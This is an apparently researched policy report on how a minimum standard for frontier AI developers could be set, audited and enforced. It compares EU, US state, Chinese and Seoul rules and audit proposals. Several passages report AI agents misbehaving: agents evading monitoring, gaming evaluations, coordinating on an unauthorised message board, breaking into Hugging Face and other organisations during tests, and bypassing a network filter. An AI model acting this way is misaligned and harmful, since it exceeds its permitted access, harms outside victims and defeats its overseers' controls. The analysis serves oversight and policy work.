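Many European Union directives on work and the environment set a minimum and let member countries go further. One requires at least four weeks of paid holiday a year. Germany's law requires only those four weeks, while France and Sweden require five. The EU has also set a 15 percent minimum for the standard rate of value-added tax since the early 1990s, and Luxembourg raised its rate from 12 percent to meet it. No member's standard rate is now below 17 percent, and Denmark's is still 25. Shoppers have limited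 ability to exploit these differences because they generally pay their own country's tax on online purchases.

Other directives fully harmonise the law, which means that member states cannot have stricter rules. Belgium had a general ban on offers that tied one product to the purchase of another. In 2009 the EU's highest court ruled that the ban was incompatible with one such directive, a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Belgium lost its stricter rule even though its government had not decided to weaken it.

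Governments that are allowed to exceed a minimum standard may still choose not to. In 2010 the British government promised to stop adding national requirements to the minimum set by EU law, a practice known as "gold-plating". Companies can use an agreed minimum to argue that anything stricter is excessive, and this argument is most persuasive when their foreign rivals face only the minimum. Governments can still reject this argument, whereas Belgium had no choice.

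### The American dispute over state AI laws

The United States is having this argument about AI. Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, so Congress could set either a floor that lets states be stricter or a single national rule that bars stricter state laws. As of early December 2026, it has done neither.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the House's ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Donald Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that some state AI laws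 already conflict with federal rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Political pressure can weaken state rules even when federal law does not pre-empt them. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In May, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over Colorado's AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one.

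The main proposal in Congress has changed a great deal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline proposing "floor preemption" instead, which would override weaker state laws but keep those that protect people more than the federal act. She has not released the full text.

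Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January, which improves the outlook for Trahan's version. Obernolte has not signed on to it, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Lau, Frame and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes, so at least four Republicans would have to support this one. Overriding a Trump veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A veto is plausible, since the White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

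Technology companies want one set of rules. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules would hurt smaller businesses most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Alan Butler of EPIC instead wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected to freezing state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI".

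Schruers has a fair point about AI laws in general, but it is weaker for the FRONTIER Act. Few small businesses can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and a developer with enough money to do so should be able to follow more than one state's reporting rules. His group estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, almost all of it extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

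A floor creates a practical problem because someone has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a federal law requires developers to report a short list of serious incidents within three days, while a state requires reports on a much longer list within 15 days. Neither law is clearly more protective. Congress could avoid years of litigation by specifying that each duty be compared separately, so that developers had to report the serious incidents within three days and the rest of the state's list within 15.

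An international agreement on AI would have to leave room for stricter rules at both the national and state levels. If it let countries exceed the minimum but Congress copied that minimum into a law that barred states from adding duties, California could no longer go beyond it.

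## Can frontier AI safety be stated as a floor that auditors can check?

If governments agree on a minimum standard for AI, someone has to be able to tell whether a developer meets it. Bank supervisors can check a bank's capital ratio, but AI safety has no comparable number. An auditor can check whether a developer ran certain tests or secured its models, but a developer could do both and still release a dangerous model.

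### What makes a capital ratio checkable

Banks keep accounts under common rules. A bank's assets must equal its capital plus what it owes, so a bank that hides a loss has to falsify at least one other figure. Auditors can also compare the accounts with outside records, such as a borrower's payments. All banks use money as a common scale, and long records of defaults show how much they tend to lose on each kind of loan. Supervisors have a legal right to inspect the accounts.

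Mehta wants to apply Basel-style banking rules to AI, but concedes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) that for AI capability "there is no accounting identity to audit". Regulators also lack loss data, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often a given test result leads to one.

Computation comes closest to something an auditor could balance like a bank's books, because a chip can't do two jobs at once. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 90 days they could do about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If the developer's records account for only 2 × 10^26, it has to explain the other 1.1 × 10^26. Some chips may have been idle, but the gap is large enough to hide a major training run.

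### Counting computation

Some laws already use the amount of computation in training to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. California's law on frontier developers starts at 10^26. Developers can estimate the computation before they start training, so they can predict whether they will cross a threshold. But the thresholds only determine who has to follow the rules, and can't show whether those developers are careful.

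The thresholds also become less useful as algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The table shows how much compute it would take later at two rates of improvement.

| Years from now | Algorithms 3 times as efficient each year | Algorithms 6 times as efficient each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
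| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The training compute required falls to 10^25 operations after about 2.1 years at the slower rate and 1.3 years at the faster one. A developer could then build an equally capable model without exceeding even the EU's threshold. The compute required would have fallen below California's threshold almost immediately.

The leading developers would probably remain above both thresholds, because they keep training larger models. The companies behind them might not, because they could reproduce an older but still dangerous capability more cheaply. Governments could lower the threshold by two-thirds each year to keep up with the slower rate, but that would also cover more and more harmless models, especially as chips get cheaper.

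Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on which computation the law counts. Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, a stage called pre-training. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. A model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP in the first stage and 4 × 10^25 in the second exceeds 10^26 only if the law counts both, as California's does. Neither threshold includes inference, the computation a model uses when it answers a question, even though a developer can often get better answers by letting a finished model work longer on each problem.

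In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues say that reinforcement learning and inference have become more important relative to pre-training. They prefer to define frontier AI by capability, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition adjusts as the field advances, but they acknowledge that it could miss a specialised model that does badly on general tests but is dangerous in one area, such as biology.

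### Testing what a model can do

A rule based on capability needs a stable way to measure capability. Suppose a model scores 60 percent on a test with the evaluator's standard software, and 95 percent with software that its developer built to help it keep track of information. If an agreement required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 percent, the choice of software would determine whether the developer needed them.

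Scoring rules can affect a model's result as much as software does. If a model completes some tasks by exploiting a flaw in the test, an evaluator could count those attempts as successes, count them as failures or leave them out, and each choice would give a different score.

Governments could agree on one test setup, which would make results comparable. But a low score would show only that the model failed in that setup, and a user might later succeed with better tools. A high score is stronger evidence, because a model that has done something dangerous in a realistic test can do it. Capability tests are therefore better at showing that a developer needs more safeguards than at showing that it doesn't.

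Researchers interviewed in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) have similar doubts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, said it was very hard to make results informative beyond a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results vary more for several interacting AI systems than for a single model. Models may also behave differently in tests than in normal use.

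Publishing the tests in an international standard would let developers train their models on the questions. Auditors therefore need private tests and a way to run them without the developer watching. Brundage and colleagues describe an early method for this. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

The tests will need frequent changes too. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* notes that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) typically revises its standards every five years, although its committees can start a revision sooner. An AI agreement could make testing a lasting duty and let a technical body replace the tests as models improve.

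### Duties that auditors can see

Port inspectors found it easier to check tankers for separate ballast tanks than to catch them discharging oil. An AI standard could likewise require equipment, records and procedures that an auditor can inspect.

| Requirement | What an auditor can verify | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Who can reach the model, and whether hired hackers can break in | A better attacker finds another way in |
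| Completed tests | The developer ran them and reported all the results | The tests miss the danger |
| Logs | Samples match what the systems did | The developer leaves something out of the records |
| Safety staff | Their number, skills and authority | Managers ignore their warnings |
| Safety case | The evidence supports each step of the argument | The argument overlooks a danger |

None of these requirements measures how much risk remains, but some are more clearly connected to safety than others. Stronger security makes it harder to steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. It is much less clear how much doubling a developer's safety staff would reduce the risk.

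A rule can also be too easy to satisfy if it requires only that a safeguard exist. OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor their internal AI agents for misbehaviour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses. Later that year, another three-week exercise, with an employee of Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Both companies would have satisfied a rule that required only monitoring. A better rule would require companies to let outsiders attack their monitoring systems and to fix any weaknesses found.

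Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out a similar limit in ISO 27001, a widely used information security standard. It covers how an organisation manages security, but an AI safety rule also has to cover how a model behaves. A certified model can respond differently to a request that nobody tested during certification.

Even an accurate audit can give a misleading picture of a company. Brundage and colleagues describe an auditor who finds that a developer's main public product is well controlled but doesn't examine an internal model with broader permissions. A company might also relax a filter or give a model a new tool soon after the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that certificates should lapse after important changes, but the industry has not agreed on how large a change has to be for a certificate to lapse.

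### What a safety case can prove

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that its model can't help a beginner make a biological weapon because experts tried to get useful instructions from it and failed. An auditor would check who the experts were, how long they tried, and whether they tested the version the developer plans to release. The developer can choose its own methods, but the auditor has to judge whether the argument is good enough.

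In May 2026 METR published an outside review of one such argument, from Anthropic's February risk report, which assessed the danger of catastrophe if the company's models automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the report's major claims and, among other things, whether Anthropic had provided adequate evidence for them. Much of the evidence was not public, including internal tests, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of how staff used the models. Anthropic had shared some of it with METR during other work.

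METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines of the changes METR had reviewed. Similarly, governments often fix faults before the Basel Committee publishes a grade. But a government can know in advance which rules Basel requires, while there is no agreed standard for how much evidence a safety case needs. Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the same argument was good enough.

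### A Basel-style formula for AI

Mehta's proposal would turn some of this evidence into numerical requirements for models that developers use internally. Its central measure is Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), the equivalent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. It estimates how much damage a model could do if it acted against its developer's intentions:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computation used in training. A is the model's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry. R is the model's reach, meaning how many users and other systems it could affect, and is measured on a similar scale.

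Mehta gives the example of an imaginary research assistant that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It can use many tools but can't release software by itself, so its autonomy score is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it also writes code to a system that feeds the company's products, so its reach is 0.15. Its ECAR is 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15, or 3.15 × 10^25.

The developer has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the model's autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper figures, which give an ECAR of about 6.4 × 10^25. The strictest requirements start at 5 × 10^25, so they apply to the model only because of the uncertainty, and the developer might avoid them by disclosing more.

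One of those requirements is 1,000 hours of expert testing. The formula gives each hour less weight if the testers work for the developer or have limited access to the model.

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
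| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The developer's testing falls 412 weighted hours short. Its own team would need about 1,370 more hours to make up the difference, while fully independent testers with full access would need 412, which gives the developer a reason to use them. The model also scores 0.62 on a measure of how consistently it behaves safely under pressure, below the required 0.75. The developer would have to stop the model from writing to the product system until an independent audit, and could not give it new users or tools.

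Developers already record training computation and could count testing hours, but there is no official scale for autonomy or reach and no agreed set of tests for the consistency score. Mehta describes the weights and thresholds as illustrative.

Because autonomy is scored on a relative scale, a system's score also depends on its rivals. Suppose a rival builds a much more autonomous system, and the research assistant's upper autonomy score falls from 0.85 to 0.60 as a result. The assistant's ECAR drops to 4.5 × 10^25, and it escapes the strictest requirements without having changed. Mehta wants the scale to move with the industry, but a minimum standard shouldn't become easier to meet because a competitor took more risk.

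Developers could also understate the risk, as German banks did with their own models. Mehta suggests that developers publish two scores, one using their own estimates and one using a standard table, and let outsiders audit both. This would expose large differences between the scores. However, the standard table for AI would rest mostly on expert judgement, whereas regulators can compare a bank's estimates with actual defaults.

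Mehta acknowledges that the formula could give "false assurance" and wants to test it in exercises first. For now, it would be more useful for deciding which models to examine most closely than for setting an international minimum.

### What auditors get to see

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. The higher levels rely less on what the company tells the auditor.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit could miss |
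|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents | Undisclosed models, documents that don't match practice |
| 2 | Months | Deeper testing, samples of logs, computing records, interviews | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | All models, training data and important decisions | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
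| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice | Completely new methods of evasion |

They estimate very roughly that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, while the highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. That is a small expense for a company that can afford a multibillion-dollar data centre. Feasibility is a bigger problem than cost. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, though they think level 4 might be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

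Access has since improved at some companies. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers roughly the access its own risk staff have, including company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how Anthropic designs its models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in a few categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

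Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, while METR is there by invitation. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes narrower agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November. METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developer. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm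 something.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access, but thezvi argues that these agreements fall well short of it. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The assessors may still find problems that an outside test would miss, because they can see unreleased models and training data.

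Auditors also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators. A standard for auditors should specify what information staff may share with them and protect those who share it.

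### Who pays the auditor

In September 2026 six American technology companies pledged at the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, NPR reported. The pledge is voluntary and doesn't settle who should pay for the work.

Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it from inside the company. The two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should do this work for a developer with which they have other significant business. A firm in that position could lose much more than its audit fee if it published a damaging report.

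The same conflict arises in shipping because shipowners choose their own classification societies. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but that this rule isn't enough because the auditor may still want to be hired again. They suggest limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and a nonprofit body to oversee auditors, with standards that need the government's final approval. They also discuss funding audits through insurers, a regulator, or an industry levy. An insurer that had to pay for an accident would have a direct interest in an accurate report, though many insurers are reluctant to cover AI risks at all.

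Nonprofit auditors don't have to charge developers if donors fund them. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Donations give it more freedom to criticise a developer, but it still needs that developer's permission to see anything confidential, which can give it a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Only a legal right of access would remove that pressure.

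An international standard would also need far more auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. Nearly all the established organisations they list are in the United States or Britain, and they knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before its release. Foreign auditors could also struggle to get the information they need, because China restricts the transfer of important data abroad and American export controls can prevent companies from sharing technical information with foreigners.

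Each country could instead use its own auditors, trained in the same methods, and let other countries check their work. Port authorities do something similar when they grade the classification societies that certify ships, but their inspectors can board a ship to see whether the society did its job. American officials reviewing a Chinese auditor, or Chinese officials reviewing an American one, would have to repeat at least some of the auditor's tests, which would require access to the models.

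## What would a minimum standard for frontier AI developers require?

Governments could take most of the wording of a minimum standard for AI from existing rules. The European Union, three American states and China all regulate frontier developers to some extent, and companies made safety promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Under all of these texts, developers should assess a model's dangers before releasing it. The texts differ on whether outsiders should check that work and on how far they cover models a company hasn't released. The coverage of unreleased models became important in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

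### Six sets of rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep models physically and digitally secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary and, by its own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information, inspect models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

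California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy much of it and take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice.

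China's binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express in September 2026 that some services need a security assessment and a filing before launch, and that regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is closer to Western concerns. It covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is only guidance.

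In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which no government can enforce. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they set themselves.

In the table, a dash means that the text creates no specific duty, and "guidance" means that only Framework 3.0 covers the subject.

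| | EU Act and code | California | New York | Illinois | China | Seoul | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models on the EU market, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only above $500m revenue | As California, if active in the state | As California | Public AI services | Companies that signed | Disputed |
| Published safety framework | Full version to regulator | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | From 2028 | – | Yes | Most |
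| Testing before release | Full risk assessment | Summary of company's own assessment | As California | As California | Security assessment for some services | Risk assessment | All, in some form |
| Outside evaluation | Usually, with exceptions | Disclose any | Disclose any | Annual audit from 2028 | Regulator may inspect | Where appropriate | Disputed |
| Security of model weights | Yes | Follow own plan | Follow own plan | Follow own plan, from 2028 | General security law | Yes | Most |
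| Incident reporting | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cyber breaches | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | General security law | – | Most, but not on the deadline |
| Whistleblowers | General EU law | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Disputed |
| Models used only internally | Mostly outside the Act | In framework, with regular summaries to the state | As California | As California, with framework from 2028 | Guidance | Partly | Disputed |
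| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | Suspension of service | None | Disputed |

The three states also require developers to warn an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Chinese and American rules agree less than they appear to, even on testing before release. Chinese assessments have concentrated on the content a service produces for the public, while the American laws deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Zhao notes that China's rules may also not cover a company that publishes a model's weights without running a service. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

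### Plans that developers write themselves

Publishing a framework adds little work for large developers, since most already have one. The framework must describe, under the state laws, how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, who makes the decisions and how it protects unreleased model weights. The company must review the framework every year.

But a company can write an undemanding plan and follow it perfectly. If it finds a promise too burdensome, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, California requires only that it publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Publication at least lets customers and rivals see when a promise is weak, and the state can fine a company for breaking its promises. An international standard could do more by specifying some of what a plan must contain. The EU code already does this to a degree by requiring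 signatories to justify the level of risk they consider acceptable, describe the safeguards they would need at each level, and estimate when their models will reach the next one.

The code is also the most specific about testing. Developers run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, for example after a certain amount of training computation. Before release, they identify each systemic risk, analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the process. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that they must also send the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market.

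Testing costs a developer money mainly by delaying release. If a new model would bring in $500 million a month, each week of delay costs about $115 million in revenue, far more than the tests themselves. That is a high price for tests that can catch a dangerous model but can't prove that a model is safe. Developers can shorten the delay by testing during training.

In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required extensive testing and a way to shut models down. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* attributes the veto to fears for the state's competitiveness in AI. SB 53, the transparency law that lawmakers passed later, contains neither requirement. This is some evidence that a government has accepted weaker safety rules to protect its industry.

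### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, might therefore not qualify as Anthropic's auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

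Such companies can easily afford the fee, but qualified auditors are scarce. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required audits only from 2030, to give the profession time to grow. The final law dropped the audit requirement, and so did New York's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports. Illinois gave the profession about 18 months to prepare. A fixed legal deadline may persuade audit firms to train people, since few will do so for clients who might never come.

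More fundamentally, the Illinois auditor checks only whether a company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in each frontier developer. As Zhao describes the plan, the evaluators would have an employee's level of access while a model is still in training, and could test whether it had crossed agreed danger thresholds. Specified dangerous capabilities would trigger checkpoints. Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedding evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment.

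Both companies had given evaluators access by November, though OpenAI's terms were narrower. This is quick progress, but either company could let its agreements lapse. Access alone also can't stop a dangerous training run. The checkpoints would be meant to do that, and someone would have to decide what happens when a model reaches one.

If rival companies agreed on a minimum standard among themselves, they might break competition law. Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, thinks EU law would allow companies to discuss common safety standards if they structured the talks carefully and didn't keep new competitors out. A legal requirement would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a government instead of making a private deal.

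Developers reasonably worry about trade secrets, since an evaluator with an employee's access could learn how to build a rival model. Anthropic dealt with this by withholding the details of its model designs from METR. Withholding them could also hide a danger that arises from the design, so a binding standard would need someone to settle disputes over what a company may withhold.

### Securing weights, reporting incidents and protecting staff

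Protecting model weights means limiting who can copy them, watching for unusual transfers and guarding against dishonest employees as well as hackers. The cost depends on which attackers a developer has to stop. RAND found that no company can yet stop the most capable government hackers, which is a good reason not to require that level of security in a minimum standard. The standard could still require a lower level, which would keep out criminals and most insiders. Developers that intend to publish their weights have less to protect, but a thief could steal an unfinished model before its developer has tested it, so the state laws cover unreleased weights.

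Incident reports take little effort to write, and the main disagreement is over how soon developers should submit them. The deadlines also start at different moments. Suppose a developer sees odd network traffic on 1 March, has good reason to suspect a critical incident on 3 March, and confirms it on 17 March. New York's 72-hour deadline would start with the reasonable suspicion, so the report would be due on 6 March. If California's 15-day deadline started with the confirmation, its report would be due on 1 April.

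Companies may fear that an early report will reveal a weakness or help someone sue them. The states exempt these reports from public records laws and let developers correct them later, and under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. These protections are reasonable and make the shorter deadline easier to defend.

California and Illinois forbid developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In California, if an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

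The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who happens to find a problem may have to rely on general employment law. It covers reports to officials and certain colleagues but not to outside evaluators, so it might not have helped the employees OpenAI fired in October. Companies can reasonably object that staff might leak secrets under the pretext of a safety complaint. A list of approved recipients would address this concern, and it could include authorised evaluators.

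Fines are the weakest part of the state laws. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, was attacked between 11 and 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the attack had probably been carried out by its own agents, whose hacking skills it had been testing (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

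METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test would score them.

Anthropic also lost control of tests. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest in April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

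All these incidents happened during testing or training. The next table shows how the main duties would have applied to the Hugging Face case if every law had been in force and had covered the model.

| Duty | Applies before release? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| State laws: follow own framework | Yes | A violation only if OpenAI had broken a promise in it |
| State laws: send summaries of internal risk assessments | Yes | A warning to officials, if OpenAI had assessed this danger |
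| State laws: publish a report on the model | No | None |
| Illinois: annual audit | Yes | Might have found weak controls |
| EU code: lighter tests during development | Yes | None on how to contain the agents |
| EU code: full assessment and report to the AI Office | Only shortly before release | Probably too late |

A rule that starts at release would not have covered the break-in, because OpenAI's agents could reach the internet without the company selling or publishing anything. The state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and they exclude access for evaluation. Huijts argues that the EU Act generally leaves out internal research models and testing before release. The EU code refers to managing risks throughout development, but it is voluntary and can't extend the Act. If the model had already been on the EU market, the Act's duties would have applied,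 though the Commission couldn't enforce them until three weeks after the attack.

California's duty to report incidents covers unreleased models, but it might not have covered this incident. A "critical safety incident" usually requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The closest fit is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law exempts tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exemption probably doesn't apply. Even so, a lawyer could argue that an unauthorised message board is not deception, or that the attack did not show a greater risk of catastrophe.

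If the duty applied, OpenAI's report to California was due by 4 August, 15 days after it identified its agents. Reports to New York and Illinois would have been due by 23 July at the latest. None of the three laws requires a developer to warn the victim, and Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI knew who was responsible.

The dangerous behaviour in these incidents arose during tests, so more testing alone would not have prevented them and could have caused more. A standard that requires developers to test for hacking skills should also require them to contain the tests. Developers would have to cut the agents off from the internet unless the test needs it, monitor messages between them, and be able to stop them all at once. Developers could object that a sealed environment makes results less realistic, but they could often use simulated companies and websites, and ask for permission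 when a test needs a live connection.

### A short floor and a fuller one

The shorter minimum standard below contains duties that several of the existing texts share. The fuller version adds duties that the July break-in and the weaknesses of those texts suggest are missing.

| Duty | Short floor | Fuller floor |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and explain changes | A regulator can reject a weak one |
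| Testing | Assess severe dangers before release and publish a summary | Agreed tests during training, with a halt if the model crosses a limit |
| Outside evaluation | Disclose whether outsiders took part | Annual audits, and embedded evaluators with a legal right of access |
| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | Outsiders try to steal them, and the developer fixes what they find |
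| Incidents | Report critical ones confidentially within 72 hours | Report every break-in to an outside system and warn the victim |
| Staff | Protect those who report dangers to officials | Also protect what they tell authorised evaluators |
| Internal models | Cover them in the framework and send officials regular summaries | Contain risky tests and get approval for live connections |
| Penalties | Fines under national law | Fines tied to revenue, and power to stop training or release |

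Parts of the short minimum standard could take effect without new laws. All three state laws require a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates international standards, and signatories to the EU code may be able to rely on those standards where they overlap with the code. The states can also accept a federal rule on incident reports in place of their own if it is at least equivalent. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would count a developer's agreement to follow the EU's safety requirements as compliance with part of the state's rules.

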